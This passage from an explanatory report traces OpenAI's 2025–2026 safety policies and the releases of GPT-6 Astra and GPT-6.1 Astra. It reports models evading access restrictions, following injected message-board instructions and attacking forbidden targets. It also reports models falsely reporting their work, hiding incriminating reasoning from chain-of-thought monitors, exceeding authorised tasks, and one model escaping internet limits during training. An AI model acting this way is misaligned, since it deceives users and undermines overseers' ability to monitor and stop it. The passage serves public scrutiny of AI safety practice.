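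The Model Spec isn't such a rule. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it admitted that current models did not fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The tests for emotional reliance that OpenAI added in 2025 come closer, but the company has not published a score that a model must reach.

Legal requirements have partly brought persuasion back into OpenAI's written rules. Its separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, published in May 2026, covers "harmful manipulation". The EU's code of practice uses that term for attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Google DeepMind's category also concerns large-scale misuse, and neither was designed to address the situation of a lonely user.

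Under the same 2025 update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

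Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while others went ahead would not help anyone. The company instead promised regular public reports on risk, which can create pressure to be cautious but do not prevent a launch. The new policy also seems at odds with Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold Claude back, which won praise because the company acted alone.

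The case for such exceptions is strongest for weapons. If one chatbot already explains how to build a bomb, a second one that refuses prevents very little. The case is much weaker for over-trust, because a chatbot that invites over-trust harms its own users. A rival's release of a flattering companion does not make a flattering ChatGPT any safer for OpenAI's users. The exception would help them only if strict rules drove many of them to the rival.

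### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and it requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

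OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the slowdown to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing another version of the framework.

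On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

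OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. A model had to pass these tests before staff could use it, and a period of restricted use followed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities at first, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to come later.

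OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The stages show that OpenAI can separate a dangerous ability from the rest of a product and give different people access to each. It did not do this for Astra's conversational abilities, which ordinary customers were due to get in full within days. That left no time to measure how readily customers believed Astra or how attached they became to it.

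OpenAI did test for related problems offline. The system card reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. It also made fewer factual errors in conversations where users had flagged an error by an earlier model. These flagged conversations are a poor guide to over-trust because they include only errors that users noticed. As with ChatGPT in 2022, the main comparison was with the previous model.

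The alignment results are more detailed. OpenAI ran several tests with its extra safeguards switched off:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target instead of solving an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

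Astra also misrepresented its work on coding tasks a quarter as often as Sol did, and it failed to mention a broken search tool a tenth as often.

OpenAI gave a reason for caution about such results. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff and software check this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra had more control over what it wrote there than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when told to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that a lack of failures in these tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

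An outside test soon supported that caution. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute stressed that no real systems were attacked. OpenAI and the institute tested Astra on different tasks, so both sets of results may be correct, but they can't both be a general measure of whether Astra stays within its limits.

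### GPT-6.1 Astra and deception

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

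The model had improved in another way, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A model trained to persist has to learn to work through some obstacles, such as a slow web page, and leave others alone, such as an access restriction.

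This kind of deception can lead users to over-trust an agent. Suppose the driver with the parking fine asks an agent to file her appeal, and it falsely reports that it sent her photographs with the form. She has no reason to check until the council rejects the appeal. She could check a fact in an answer against another source, but the agent's report may be her only evidence of what it did.

A more capable model can therefore mislead people more often. Suppose an old version fails at 10 tasks in 100 and admits it in 8 cases, leaving 2 false reports. A new version fails at only 6 but admits it in 3, leaving 3 false reports. It completes more work, and a customer who believes its reports ends up wrong more often. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the model's scores.)

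None of this tested emotional reliance. An agent can report its work honestly and still encourage a lonely teenager to talk all night. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model for misleading users about its actions, which its 2025 promise on deception covered. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do with an honest model that made people dependent.

Outsiders can't tell how poorly a model must test before OpenAI holds it back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it tried to get around warnings in 19% of one set of tests. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably did worse on something similar, but its scores aren't public. Press accounts also did not name the person who decided to hold it back.

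The timing suggests that the decision put OpenAI at some disadvantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that the news came the day Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But releasing a model that its own tests had found deceptive would have been risky for a company already in legal trouble. Florida was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. OpenAI also had other products to offer. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and on 22 September the company had added information about two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card.

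OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI promoted the new model's skill with spreadsheets and slides and its lower cost than Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg's report gave no scores for honesty or for staying within scope, the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

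The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to public release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says these include "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and that OpenAI accepts they will slow its releases. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, its staff had needed about two and a half hours to stop a training run after a different model got around its internet restrictions, although an alert came after 15 minutes.
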